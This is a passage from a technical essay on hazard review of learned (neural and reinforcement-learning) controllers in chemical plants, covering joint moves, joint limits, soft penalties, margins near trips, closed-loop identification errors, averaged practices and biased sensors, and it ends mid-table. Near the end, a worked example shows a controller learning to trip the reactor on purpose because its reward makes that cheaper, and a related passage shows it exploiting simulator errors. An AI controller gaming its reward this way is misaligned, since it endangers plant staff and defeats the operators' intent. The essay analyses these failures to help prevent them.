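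Moves that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together when they all respond to the same false reading. Suppose the reactor is at 84 °C and the only fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C low. The network receives a reading of 79 °C and, as it was trained to do, warms the reactor by raising feed 5%, cutting coolant 4.5% and raising preheat 2 °C. None of these moves uses more than half its range, but together they bring the reactor to 89 °C. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it does not sound.

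A controller can move several variables at once without any fault. If it acts every minute, it sets a combination of moves 525,600 times a year, so the low probability of two independent failures can't be used to estimate how often a bad combination will occur.

Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* makes the same argument about ordinary controllers. If an engineer enters the wrong setpoints for the level controllers on two distillation columns, both columns can overload a shared overhead system. Such dependent failures can be as likely as single ones because they stem from a single failure. Primatech also explains that safeguards against each failure may not be enough, because a team may have decided that the lesser consequences needed no safeguard. In the example reactor, the temperature stays below the alarm in the separate rows for maximum feed, minimum coolant and maximum preheat. A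 team could reasonably leave the safeguard column blank in all three, and would then have no safeguard against the combination that reaches 95 °C.

The worksheet has a place for moves made together. Primatech describes "global nodes", which are extra sections of a study for events that affect several parts of the plant, such as a power failure. A learned controller could have its own global node, where reviewers examine its combined output.

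### What a learned policy changes

A process engineer could object that multivariable controllers and operators have moved several variables together for decades. Joint moves are also much of what the owner is paying for. The AI at Yokkaichi controls two valves together. At a refinery in Kawasaki, Japan, ENEOS (2024) put an AI system in charge of a crude oil distillation unit. The system reads up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. ENEOS reports better stability and efficiency than manual operation, but does not say what limits apply to combinations of moves.

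Joint moves are normal, as the objection says, but the two kinds of controller handle the constraint differently. Model predictive control checks the whole combination of moves before making them, so if its model predicted 92 °C against a constraint of 88 °C, it would choose different moves. Brandner and Lucia note that the nonlinear version handles hard constraints on several variables directly. A learned policy normally goes straight from readings to moves. The constraint influenced its training, but nothing calculates the resulting temperature when it chooses a move unless engineers add that step.

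Reviewers can inspect a linear predictive controller's gains to confirm that it models feed as heating the reactor and coolant as cooling it. A neural network has no such list of gains, and it may combine moves sensibly at normal feed rates but not at high ones.

The checks in predictive control are only as good as its model. Brandner and Lucia say the optimisation is often intractable for very complex processes. Rosenthal tried a wide range of tunings for a linear predictive controller, and none performed best both at the normal operating point and away from it. A learned policy may well choose better moves in such a plant, but someone still has to check those moves in combination.

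### How many combinations are there?

If each variable can go up, go down or stay the same, n variables have 3ⁿ patterns, or 3ⁿ − 1 excluding the one where nothing moves. The table includes a second ENEOS unit, which extracts butadiene. Preferred Networks, the co-developer, reports that the AI there adjusts nine valves simultaneously. The table also includes the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a common test.

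| System | Variables | Patterns | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 2 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| Example reactor | 3 | 26 | 26 minutes |
| ENEOS butadiene unit | 9 | 19,682 | 8 working weeks |
| Tennessee Eastman process | 12 | 531,440 | 221 working weeks |
| ENEOS crude oil unit | 13 | 1,594,322 | 664 working weeks |

These counts cover direction only. They leave out the size of each move, the order of the moves and the state of the plant.

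A list that covers moves of only one or two variables at a time is much shorter, with 288 patterns for twelve variables. Like pairwise context tables, though, it would miss the combination that takes the example reactor to 95 °C.

Using several smaller controllers also reduces the count for each one. Bloor and colleagues note that designers of large plants already tend towards hierarchical and distributed control because the number of states becomes unmanageable. But the plant still responds to the controllers' combined moves, and there may be no single controller responsible for them. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) extends STPA to unsafe combinations of actions by different controllers, using abstraction to keep the number of combinations manageable. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the method found causes that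 an earlier analysis had missed. A plant could use it where a learned controller, conventional loops and an operator share a unit.

### Grouping by hazard

A team can avoid checking most combinations of deviations by starting from the hazard. For "reactor too hot", the team asks which direction of each variable adds heat, such as more feed, less coolant or more preheat. The worst case is all of these together. With twelve variables and five hazards, this takes 60 judgements instead of 531,440.

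For the example reactor, one row for "too hot" and one for "too cold" cover all nine hazardous combinations in its context table. Another six patterns, which leave the reactor within 1 °C of normal, need a row for masking. Two of these six use up all the spare cooling.

Grouping works only if each variable always affects the process in the same direction. Extra cold feed may cool a reactor at first, then heat it once the feed reacts. The team would have to split such a variable into an early effect and a late one, or check it in a simulator.

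Energy and mass balances help to find the right groups. For a reactor, the team can compare the heat supplied by the reaction and the feed with the heat removed by the coolant. For the distillation column, it can compare the flow of top product with the amount of light component in the feed, which detects the dangerous direction without listing combinations of reflux and boilup. A balance should include capacity as well as the difference between the two sides, because a masked reactor is in balance but has no spare cooling capacity.

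### Joint limits

A joint limit restricts the combination directly. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe STPA's safety constraints in much the same way, as combinations of values that mark the border of a system's safe state. For the example reactor, the limit could be

0.4f − 0.4c + 0.6p ≤ 4

which keeps the planned temperature at or below 88 °C. The worksheet then needs only one row for overheating by joint moves, with "combined heating effect above 4 °C" as the deviation.

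The alternative to a joint limit is to tighten the separate limits until their worst combination is safe. The limits would then be about ±3.6% for feed and coolant and ±1.8 °C for preheat. This would rule out 95% of the combinations the controller could use before, compared with about 15% under the joint limit.

This limit wrongly treats moves that cancel each other as adding no risk. If the controller raises all three variables to their upper limits, the formula gives 87 °C and the limit allows it. But if the true effects of feed and preheat are 20% stronger and that of coolant is 20% weaker, the reactor reaches 89.2 °C. A safer version would use those pessimistic effects in the formula and require the result to stay below 89 °C. A separate limit can protect the coolant reserve.

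Designers can also choose outputs that reduce the effect of errors. Skogestad and colleagues replaced reflux with the flow of top product as one of the two variables their controller set. The plant was still strongly directional, but 20% errors no longer caused large swings, because an error in boilup didn't change how much material left at each end. A learned controller could use the same outputs.

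The control system also needs a rule for when the controller's output breaks the joint limit. Suppose the output is 10% more feed, 5% less coolant and 2 °C more preheat, which would give 91.2 °C. The control system could shrink all three moves by about 45%, which reduces the extra feed. It could instead keep the feed and preheat and set coolant 3% above normal, which uses some of the reserve. Process engineers should choose between these options beforehand, since the network doesn't make that choice.

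When a plant has no trustworthy formula, engineers can test each combination in a simulator before allowing it. Rosenthal did this for a language model that proposed pairs of purity setpoints every five minutes. For each proposal, the system ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead. If the proposal broke any of nine constraints, the system blocked it and used the last accepted setpoints instead. At one operating point, this cut the worst control error from 11.5 to 0.77 on the study's scale. The check had an unusual advantage because the "plant" was itself a simulation, which it could copy exactly. It could still miss the start of a bad sequence and catch only the end.

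In a larger set of runs, 534 of the check's 590 interventions happened where the product specification was exactly at a safety limit, so the check could block even a well-behaved controller. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the specification, the limits and the check together. On the example reactor, a target of 84 °C leaves a 4 °C margin below the joint limit of 88 °C, but a target of 88 °C would leave none.

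## When does running close to constraints become a hazard?

The most profitable way to run a plant often puts it at a limit. If every extra 1% of feed earns the same amount, profit rises until a limit stops the feed from increasing. Process engineers call a limit where profit is highest an active constraint. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, states that keeping to active constraints is usually the most important part of running a plant economically. In one example, a compressor at full speed limits gas production, and the control scheme cuts the feed from the well just enough to match. The scheme uses only PID loops and simple switches, so plants don't need a neural network to run at their limits.

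A deviation entry needs a margin and duration that distinguish profitable running at a limit from dangerous running. To choose them, the team needs to know what keeps the plant safe at that limit.

### How the reward sets the margin

Developers usually train a learned controller to respect a limit by subtracting a penalty from its reward when the process crosses that limit. This is a soft constraint, because crossing still increases the total reward if the gain is larger than the penalty. A hard constraint allows no crossing, however large the gain. Brandner and Lucia note that reinforcement learning mostly uses soft constraints in practice.

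Suppose the controller of the example reactor gains 1 point for each 1% of extra feed. Each extra 1% warms the reactor by 0.4 °C, so a degree of warming brings 2.5 points. The controller loses w points for each degree above 88 °C, and the temperature varies around its average in a normal distribution (a bell curve). A small rise in the average adds to the penalty only while the reactor is above 88 °C, so warming increases the average score until the fraction of time spent above 88 °C reaches 2.5/w.

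| Penalty per degree above 88 °C | Time above 88 °C | Best average if standard deviation is 2 °C | Best average if it is 1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | 88.0 °C | 88.0 °C |
| 25 points | 10% | 85.4 °C | 86.7 °C |
| 250 points | 1% | 83.3 °C | 85.7 °C |

A developer who picks 25 points has accepted 144 minutes a day above the limit, probably without knowing it. The last column also shows that if the temperature becomes steadier, a controller with the same reward runs the reactor closer to the limit, so the time above it stays the same.

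Few developers seem to choose the weight this way. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies on heating and cooling control that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) describes deliberately keeping the penalty at the same order of magnitude as the economic reward so that the penalty would not dominate. That may suit a greenhouse, but the penalty for exceeding a reactor's temperature limit probably should dominate. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that different weights can produce anything from aggressive control with large violations to cautious control with poor performance.

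Predictive controllers often soften their limits too. *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025) does so because a disturbance can make it impossible to satisfy every limit, which would leave the optimiser without a solution.

### Limits met on average

A reactor that spends half its time at 84 °C and half at 92 °C exactly meets an average limit of 88 °C, but it is above its alarm threshold half the time. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) warns that a constraint satisfied in expectation may still have a high probability of being violated.

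Some training methods try to approximate a hard constraint by raising the penalty weight for as long as violations continue. Liebeskind and colleagues tested two of them on a simulated house in Brussels, where the controller had to keep the temperature within comfort bounds using as little energy as possible. Compared with the same algorithms at the largest weight in the main comparison, these methods reduced violations by 43% and 11% and used about 30% more energy. Both methods ended up with a very large penalty weight rather than a hard constraint, and they still broke the bounds. No controller could have complied at every step, however, because the heat pump could not cool the house and some runs began outside the bounds.

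Brandner and Lucia trained 288 agents to control a simulated polymerisation reactor directly, with a high penalty for breaking constraints. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke constraints in less than 5% of the states they visited. The best broke them in 1.54%. The agents that only adjusted an operating recipe broke no constraints in the same test.

### From 84 °C to 88 °C

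Suppose the example reactor's hourly temperatures are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. At an average of 84 °C, the trip at 94 °C is five standard deviations away. The chance of a reading that high is about 0.00000029, which gives 0.0025 crossings over the 8,760 hours in a year, or one every 400 years. At an average of 88 °C, the trip is three standard deviations away and the chance is 0.00135, so the reactor reaches the trip level about 12 times a year.

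| Average | Standard deviation | Time at or above the alarm | Trip-level crossings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 °C | 2 °C | 0.6% | 0.0025 |
| 88 °C | 2 °C | 31% | 12 |
| 88 °C | 1 °C | 16% | 0.000009 |
| 86.5 °C | 1 °C | 0.6% | Practically none |

The move from 84 to 88 °C uses up 40% of the distance to the trip but multiplies the crossings by nearly 5,000.

The third row gives the argument for running close to constraints. If the learned controller halves the variation, the reactor at 88 °C reaches the trip level far less often than it did at 84 °C. This is a good argument, and plants have used it for decades to justify better control. Muske and Finegan explain in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit* that analysts commonly assume advanced control will halve the standard deviation, then calculate how far the average can move towards the limit.

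The effect was also measured on a real distillation column, whose ethanol product had to be at least 74% pure by weight. Better control cut the standard deviation of the purity from 2.5 to 0.26 percentage points, and the average purity fell from 79.8% to 74.5%. Violations stayed almost the same, at 4.2% of readings before and 4.3% after, because the plant used all of the improvement to recover more ethanol.

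### When the controller drops out

Lower variation protects the process only while the learned controller is running. If the controller drops out and the conventional loops hold its last setpoints, the standard deviation returns to 2 °C with the reactor still at 88 °C, and crossings return to a rate of 12 a year. Less than two hours a year in that condition would return the risk to its old level at 84 °C. On the ethanol column, the old variation around the new average would put about 41% of readings below the purity limit, if readings were normally distributed.

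Conventional advanced controllers are out of service for much longer than two hours a year. An older Oil & Gas Journal article, *Best practices improve control system performance*, gives an average uptime of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. If the example reactor stayed at 88 °C throughout that much downtime, it would reach the trip level about two or three times a year. An operator would presumably lower the target long before then, but the team should check that a procedure requires it.

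Performance can also fade without a dropout. The same article reports that such applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. If the example reactor's standard deviation increased from 1 to 1.5 °C, the screen would still show the controller as on, but crossings at 88 °C would rise to about one every four years, roughly 100 times the original rate at 84 °C.

Steadier control also does little about equipment faults, which is probably the most serious objection to the defence. A 20% loss of coolant heats the reactor by 8 °C, enough to reach the trip from 88 °C but not from 84 °C. The old margin covered blocked strainers and stuck valves as well as everyday variation, and halving the variation doesn't make strainers block less often.

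### What the calculation leaves out

In a real reactor, a hot hour usually follows another hot hour, so the 12 crossings might come as three four-hour episodes. Hourly readings also miss short peaks. The calculation ignores any response to the alarm, which would prevent some crossings. It also assumes the same variation at both averages, although the temperature of an exothermic reactor may well vary more as it rises. Experiments by the controller would add variation, and other variables at their limits would use up the capacity to correct it.

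The normal distribution is the weakest assumption. For the ethanol column, it predicts that about 1% of readings would violate the limit before the improvement and 2% after, but the actual rate was about 4% in both periods. Muske and Finegan found two separate peaks in the earlier data and a skewed tail in the later data. Even the measured rates are based on only about five violations before the improvement and two after. The figure of 0.0025 a year depends on events five standard deviations out, which no plant has enough records to check, so it is useful only for comparison.

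Safety margins must be much larger if they don't assume a normal distribution. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts from a bound that holds for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation. For a 1% chance of crossing the limit, the bound requires a margin of about 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. The example reactor, which has a limit of 88 °C, would have to run at 68 °C, which is cold enough for unreacted feed to build up. The paper describes the bound as overly conservative and shrinks the margin by a tuned factor, which is sensible but makes the protection depend on the tuning.

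### More demands on the trip

Each time the reactor reaches 94 °C, it places a demand on the trip. The safety study based the trip's required reliability on an assumed number of demands a year, and running close to the constraint can make that number wrong.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain the rules in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for trips, in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*. More than one demand a year puts a trip in high-demand mode. A high-demand trip that has to meet safety integrity level 2, the second of four levels, must tolerate a hardware fault, whereas a low-demand trip at that level need not. In their worked example, an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year raises the required level from 2 to 3 under one permitted method of calculation. It also raises the number of tests from about 4 to 36 a year, and they warn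 that very frequent testing would wear the equipment.

King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for how often a demand finds a simple trip broken:

H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the number of dangerous trip failures a year, D the number of demands a year, and T the years between tests. In King's example, the trip fails dangerously once in 25 years and is tested yearly. With one demand in ten years, an accident happens about once in 500 years. With 12 demands a year, as in the reactor at 88 °C, an accident happens about once in 25 years, because a demand almost always follows a hidden failure before the next test.

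Safety studies can get demand rates badly wrong. King describes an oil and gas project whose engineers expected few demands on a high-pressure trip, until operations staff estimated about 22 a year based on similar plants they had experience with. In five samples from specialists, between 1% and 10% of trips were in high-demand mode. None of this evidence involves a learned controller, and no published plant record appears to compare trip demands before and after one took over. A plant could easily make this comparison, since it should already record every trip.

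### Standing alarms and equipment wear

At 88 °C with the old variation, the alarm is active for about 2,700 hours a year, and the temperature reaches the trip level in only 12 of them. An operator who has watched the alarm clear by itself hundreds of times will reasonably stop treating it as urgent. Better control that reduces the standard deviation to 1 °C doesn't fix this, because the alarm is still active for about 1,400 hours a year and the temperature almost never reaches the trip level. "Alarm with operator response" can then no longer count on the worksheet as a safeguard against a blocked strainer.

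Lowering the average to 86.5 °C is a better remedy than raising the alarm to 91 °C. If the reactor warms by 0.5 °C a minute, raising the alarm cuts the operator's time before the trip from ten minutes to six. Lowering the average restores the old alarm rate and keeps more than half of the move towards the limit. The controller could also drop out for about 28 hours a year, instead of two, before the risk of a trip returned to its old level.

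An alarm also needs a defined response. A heater tube overheated and ruptured at Marathon's renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California. The plant lacked effective alarms for tube temperatures above safe limits, according to AIHA (2025), an American occupational health association. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Marathon Martinez Renewable Fuels Fire* recommended alarms with predetermined actions, including when to stop troubleshooting and move people away. A misaligned valve and blocked air supply caused the overheating, so the accident is evidence about alarms, not about running at a limit for a long time.

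Wear depends more directly on time. If corrosion doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, as many chemical reactions roughly do, a part that lasts ten years at 84 °C lasts about seven and a half at 88 °C. An inspection planned for year eight would come too late, even though no single day looked unusual. Deposits may also build up faster on hotter surfaces, which would reduce cooling when the reactor needs more of it. There seem to be no published plant measurements of either effect under a learned controller.

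### Writing time into the entry

Equipment engineers have a format for limits that depend on time. API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) is a guide to setting limits that keep equipment from degrading unexpectedly. Davis, in *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, describes three levels of limit. Exceeding a critical limit requires immediate action. Exceeding a standard limit, such as one on the skin temperature of a heater tube, matters if it lasts for a set time. Exceeding an informational limit usually requires no response from operators but may change the inspection plan. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) similarly describes a zone where operation could shorten equipment life without posing an immediate safety risk.

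A deviation entry can use this format. For instance, the owner of the example reactor might agree to an average of 86.5 °C while the learned controller is on, and 84 °C while it is off.

| Part of the entry | Short excursion | Long running near the limit | Controller drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 89 °C | 88 °C | Target above 84 °C with the controller off |
| Margin to the trip | 5 °C | 6 °C | Less than 10 °C |
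| Time | 2 minutes | More than 4 hours in a day | 15 minutes |
| Response | Operator cuts feed by 10% | Operator lowers the target to 84 °C, and an engineer looks for the reason | Control system lowers the target to 84 °C |

The four-hour figure comes from the same arithmetic as before. With an average of 86.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the reactor spends about 1.6 hours a day above 88 °C and exceeds four hours on about seven days a year by chance. If the average has drifted up to 88 °C, the reactor exceeds four hours almost every day, so the rule distinguishes drift from chance well. It would still allow a controller to keep the reactor above 88 °C for exactly four hours every day, or 28 hours a week. A second limit of 20 hours a week would flag that.

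## How can a controller's output look right and be wrong?

In the example reactor, a coolant setpoint 3% below normal is a mistake if the reactor is already too hot. It would not worry anyone watching, though, because it is well inside the controller's 10% limit, the records contain thousands like it, and the controller may have moved there gradually.

A controller's output can stay within its permitted range, its permitted rate of change and its usual values, but still be wrong for the actual state of the plant. A novelty detector may not flag this deviation, because the state can be entirely familiar. The guide word "wrong" covers it but gives a team nothing to check. What to check depends on how the error arose. A network can learn a false effect from plant records, average two incompatible practices, act on a false measurement, or learn a strategy that scores well only because its simulator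 or reward is faulty.

### False cause and effect

Suppose a disturbance, such as a warmer coolant supply, would heat the example reactor by d °C. Operators respond by raising coolant by 2d%, which lowers the temperature by 0.8d °C and leaves the reactor 0.2d °C too hot.

| Disturbance | Coolant | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| +1 °C | +2% | 84.2 °C |
| +3 °C | +6% | 84.6 °C |
| +5 °C | +10% | 85 °C |

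A regression of temperature on coolant from these records gives a rise of 0.1 °C for each extra 1% of coolant, when the true effect is a fall of 0.4 °C. The false line fits every record exactly, so a test on held-back records would not reveal the error. If the reactor were at 85 °C with coolant at its normal flow, a controller using this line would cut coolant by 10% to cool the reactor by 1 °C. The reactor would instead settle at 89 °C and set off the alarm.

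The figure of 0.1 comes from the operators, not the reactor. They add 10% of coolant for each degree the reactor ends up above 84 °C, and 0.1 is the inverse of 10. Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data*, explain why this happens with two equations:

y = Gu + v

u = C(r − y), which rearranges to y = r − u/C

Here y is the measurement, u the control move, G the effect of the plant, v the disturbances, C the controller and r the setpoint. Both equations hold for the same data. A fitted model tends toward G when setpoint changes cause most of the variation, and toward −1/C, the negative inverse of the controller, when disturbances cause most of it. A plant that holds one setpoint for months is close to the worst case, in which disturbances cause all the variation.

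In one real metal caster, a valve controls the height of molten metal in a mould. The company fitted models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which performed very poorly because the models had mostly captured the inverse of the old controller. In a later experiment, engineers added test signals to the valve position and used only the data at the test frequencies. Although this discarded most of the data, the resulting model was very close to the theoretical one.

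The same approach would work on the example reactor. Suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and engineers add random coolant moves on top of the operators' usual response.

| Standard deviation of test moves | Effect of 1% more coolant, fitted to all records |
|---|---|
| No test moves | +0.10 °C |
| 1% | 0 °C |
| 2% | −0.15 °C |
| 5% | −0.33 °C |

Even large test moves leave the estimate short of −0.4 °C if the engineers fit all the data together. With enough data, they get −0.4 °C from test moves of any size by using only the temperature changes that follow those moves.

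A team can also check whether records contain feedback before training on them. NI's *Closed-Loop Systems Model Estimation Methods* describes estimating the response to a control move at negative delays, meaning before the move. A change in coolant can't affect the temperature before it happens, so a significant response at those delays means that someone or something was adjusting the coolant in reaction to temperature.

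Neural networks have the same problem. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) note that feedback biases standard estimates by correlating control moves with measurement noise. Switching the feedback off to collect cleaner data is often infeasible or too expensive, according to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025). Meroi and colleagues instead build a copy of the existing controller into the plant model, which restricts the model to plants that this controller would keep stable. In their experiments, this worked better than direct fitting when the test signals were weak. The method requires an explicit description of the controller, so it can't be used with records of operators working by hand. Its stability guarantee also assumes that the controller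 is stable on its own, which the integral part of a PID controller is not.

A network that copies the operators' moves avoids the false effect because it never estimates what coolant does, but it also copies their habit of leaving the reactor 0.2d °C too hot. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't inherently remove such a lasting offset either, whereas the integral part of a PID loop does. The false effect is most dangerous in a simulator fitted to plant history, because a controller trained there would learn to cut coolant when the reactor is hot and would score well for it.

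### Wrong-sign gains and their remedies

Process engineers have known about this danger for more than twenty years. A gain is the change in an output per unit change in an input, and a model whose gain has the wrong sign will move a valve in the wrong direction.

*Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (Hartman, 2000) proposed restricting the gains during training. A related patent assigned to Pavilion Technologies, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* (Hartman, Piche and Gerules, 2006), gives the procedure. The user sets bounds on each gain, and training minimises a combination of the error on the data and the violation of those bounds. The algorithm increases the weight on the bounds when the model exceeds one, and reduces it in smaller steps when the model satisfies them. The method is meant for data that covers only part of the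 input range.

Turner and Guiver, who worked for the software company Aspentech, listed ten reasons why neural networks should never directly affect a process plant. One was that gain inversion makes valves close when they should open. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, they rejected Hartman's method because it checks the gains at only a tiny sample of possible inputs, so an inversion could remain at any other input.

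Turner and Guiver's alternative, the bounded derivative network, guarantees that the model's slope stays within set limits for every input. An ordinary network often uses tanh, whose value lies between −1 and 1. Turner and Guiver used its integral, so tanh appears in the model's slope instead of its output. For example, the function log(cosh x) + 1.1x has a slope of tanh x + 1.1, which stays between 0.1 and 2.1. Developers can calculate such bounds from the network's weights and enforce them during training. Far from the data, the model continues in a straight line with a slope inside the bounds.

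Turner and Guiver report more than 30 uses in polymer production, including a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. But they were selling the remedy, and their paper describes no incident in which a neural network moved a valve the wrong way. Their theoretical point about checking a sample of inputs is still sound.

Constraining only the sign of coolant's effect isn't enough. If developers train a linear model on the operators' records above and require only that coolant must not heat the reactor, the best fit is an effect of zero. A controller that inverts this model would request an infinite amount of coolant. If the developers instead require an effect between −0.2 and −0.6 °C per 1% of coolant, the best fit is −0.2 °C. The controller then adds 5% of coolant to cool the reactor by 1 °C, when 2.5% would do. This cools the reactor by 2 °C instead of 1 °C, though the change is in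 the right direction.

Researchers still either build the known direction of an effect into the network's structure or add a penalty during training, as in *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024). For a network that outputs control moves directly, engineers could require that the coolant setpoint never falls when the temperature reading rises and everything else stays the same. Both approaches require someone to know the direction of the effect.

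### Averaging two sound practices

Suppose the example reactor has cooled to 74 °C, where the reaction is slow. One shift of operators stops the feed until the reactor recovers. Another shift keeps the feed at its normal rate and adds 20 °C of preheat, which brings the reactor above 78 °C in ten minutes. Both practices work, though a controller would need wider limits than usual to follow either.

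A network trained on equal numbers of records from the two shifts is likely to output half the normal feed and 10 °C of extra preheat. The extra heat entering the reactor is proportional to the feed rate multiplied by the extra preheat, so this combination supplies only a quarter of the extra heat that full feed and full preheat would. Suppose that is just enough to keep the reactor at 74 °C, where the reaction consumes feed at 30% of the normal rate. Feed enters at 50% of the normal rate, so unreacted feed builds up at 20%. After three hours the reactor contains 36 minutes' worth of normal feed, ignoring any that leaves with the product. With full feed and full preheat, at most seven minutes' worth would have built up. If the reactor then warms up, the accumulated feed can react and release its heat in a short time.

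The network averages because its training usually minimises the squared error. If half the records have a feed of 0% and half have 100%, always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 2,500, compared with an average of 5,000 for always predicting 0% or always predicting 100%.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) lists several reasons why experts act differently in what looks like the same state. They may have different styles or equally good options, or they may know something that the network's inputs leave out. The reason matters on a plant. If the operators who stopped the feed had just heard from the laboratory that the catalyst was failing, choosing one practice for every cold reactor would be wrong too. The network would need the laboratory result as an input.

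Averaging can also occur without human operators. Developers often train a network to imitate a predictive controller because the network calculates moves faster. If the optimiser finds different solutions for the same state, the network averages them. Okamoto, Ren and colleagues, in *Approximation of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Mixture Density Networks*, measured the harm from this averaging on a simulated benchmark with two state variables. They solved the control problem for 103,041 starting states and found two or three distinct good moves for about 44% of them. One remedy they tried was a mixture density network, which gives several candidate moves with a probability for each.

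| Controller | Training moves | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | None | 256.3 |
| Ordinary network | One good move per state, chosen at random | 426.5 |
| Ordinary network | Lowest-cost move for each state | 275.6 |
| Mixture network with three components | One good move per state, chosen at random | 262.3 |

Averaging made the ordinary network's cost 66% higher than the predictive controller's. A larger network would probably not have helped, because in a simpler problem with two equally good moves, the error stayed at about 0.33 with one, two or three hidden layers. Training on a single best move per state removed most of the excess cost. On a plant, the equivalent is for the operators to agree on one practice before training. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) similarly weights the training examples so that the network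 learns one solution.

A network that keeps both practices can also go wrong by switching between them. In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to control a robot arm. Such a model generates moves by gradually removing random noise, and it can represent several distinct solutions. Without further measures, the controller could switch solutions from one step to the next and make the arm jerk. Steering each move towards the previous one reduced this problem. On the example reactor, a controller that alternated every minute between no feed and full feed would supply half the full feed on average, the same amount as a blend of the two practices.

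It is unclear how often averaging causes trouble in practice. Datres and colleagues found few states with several distinct expert actions in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and ordinary regression remained competitive there. Plants with several shifts may well have more such states.

The usual accuracy figures would hardly reveal such an error. If cold states make up 0.1% of the records and the feed is wrong by 50 percentage points in each, they add only 2.5 to the mean squared error, about as much as an error of 1.6 points in every record. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) warns that mean squared error alone can mislead when judging an approximate controller, and trains its network to reduce the largest error instead. Where a network has averaged different practices, the best measure is probably the distance from its move to the nearest good one, which Okamoto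 and colleagues used.

### Biased sensors and estimated measurements

Suppose the example reactor's temperature sensor drifts downwards by 0.1 °C a week. After 30 weeks it reads 3 °C low. The controller has kept the reading at 84 °C by gradually reducing coolant to 7.5% below normal, without making any single unusual move, and the reactor is really at 87 °C.

A PID loop would make the same mistake, but a neural network can also be biased from the start if it was trained on biased sensor data (Wen, 2023, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*). Repairing the sensor can then cause the deviation. If the sensor read 3 °C low throughout the training period, operators who wanted good product learned to hold the reading at 81 °C, when the reactor was at 84 °C, and the network copied them. After a technician recalibrates the sensor, the network still holds the reading at 81 °C, but the reactor is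 now at 81 °C too, which leaves only 3 °C before unreacted feed starts to build up. The maintenance procedure should therefore treat recalibration of any sensor the network uses as a change to the controller.

Many plants also use soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity the plant can't measure continuously. For instance, a laboratory might measure the unreacted feed in the product every eight hours, while a soft sensor estimates it every minute from temperature, feed rate and coolant flow.

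A soft sensor can learn a false effect from controlled data too. Operators add coolant when the reactor is hot, and a hotter reactor leaves less unreacted feed, so the soft sensor may learn to estimate less unreacted feed whenever coolant rises. This does little harm while operators keep controlling the reactor the same way. But a learned controller rewarded for a low estimate can lower it by adding coolant, which cools the reactor and leaves more feed unreacted. The next laboratory result, which would show the error, may be eight hours away.

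### Errors in the simulator or the reward

A controller trained in a simulator tends to pick moves that the simulator overrates, much as offline learning tends to pick overrated moves that nobody has tried. Suppose a simulator's temperature predictions are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 °C. Among 20 operating points that are actually equally hot, the one it predicts to be coolest will on average be 1.9 °C hotter than predicted. A controller trained to avoid high temperatures would favour that point. A validation report comparing the simulator with past operation could correctly give an average error of zero without revealing this problem.

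Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about quantities in a model from uncertainty about the model's structure. Developers often vary uncertain quantities, such as the rate of fouling, during training, but they can't vary a side reaction that they left out of the simulator. If that reaction starts at 86 °C and spoils the product, the controller will run at 87 °C whenever the simulated profit is higher there.

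The reward can be wrong even when the simulator is right. Suppose developers deduct one point a minute for each degree away from 84 °C, plus 100 points for a trip, and the simulation stops when the reactor trips. A disturbance holds the reactor at 87 °C for the last 200 minutes of a run, and the controller has no spare coolant. Staying at 87 °C would lose 600 points. If the controller instead adds feed and preheat so that the reactor warms by 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor trips after 14 minutes. The controller then loses only 191 points, 91 for temperature and 100 for the trip, so it learns to trip the reactor.

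On the real plant this would look like a disturbance that grew out of control, because each move was within its limits and the reactor was already warm. The developers could prevent it by penalizing the production lost after a trip, or by continuing the simulation through shutdown and restart.

Further training on the real process can correct errors a controller learned from a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for batch processes that trains a controller on an approximate model and then adapts it to the plant. The method outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller, but any mistakes the controller makes while adapting affect the real plant.

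### Who could notice?

Range and rate checks can't detect any of these errors, since the deviation by definition passes them. Each of the other common checks can detect errors from some causes.

| Check | False effect | Averaged practices | Biased sensor | Simulator or reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
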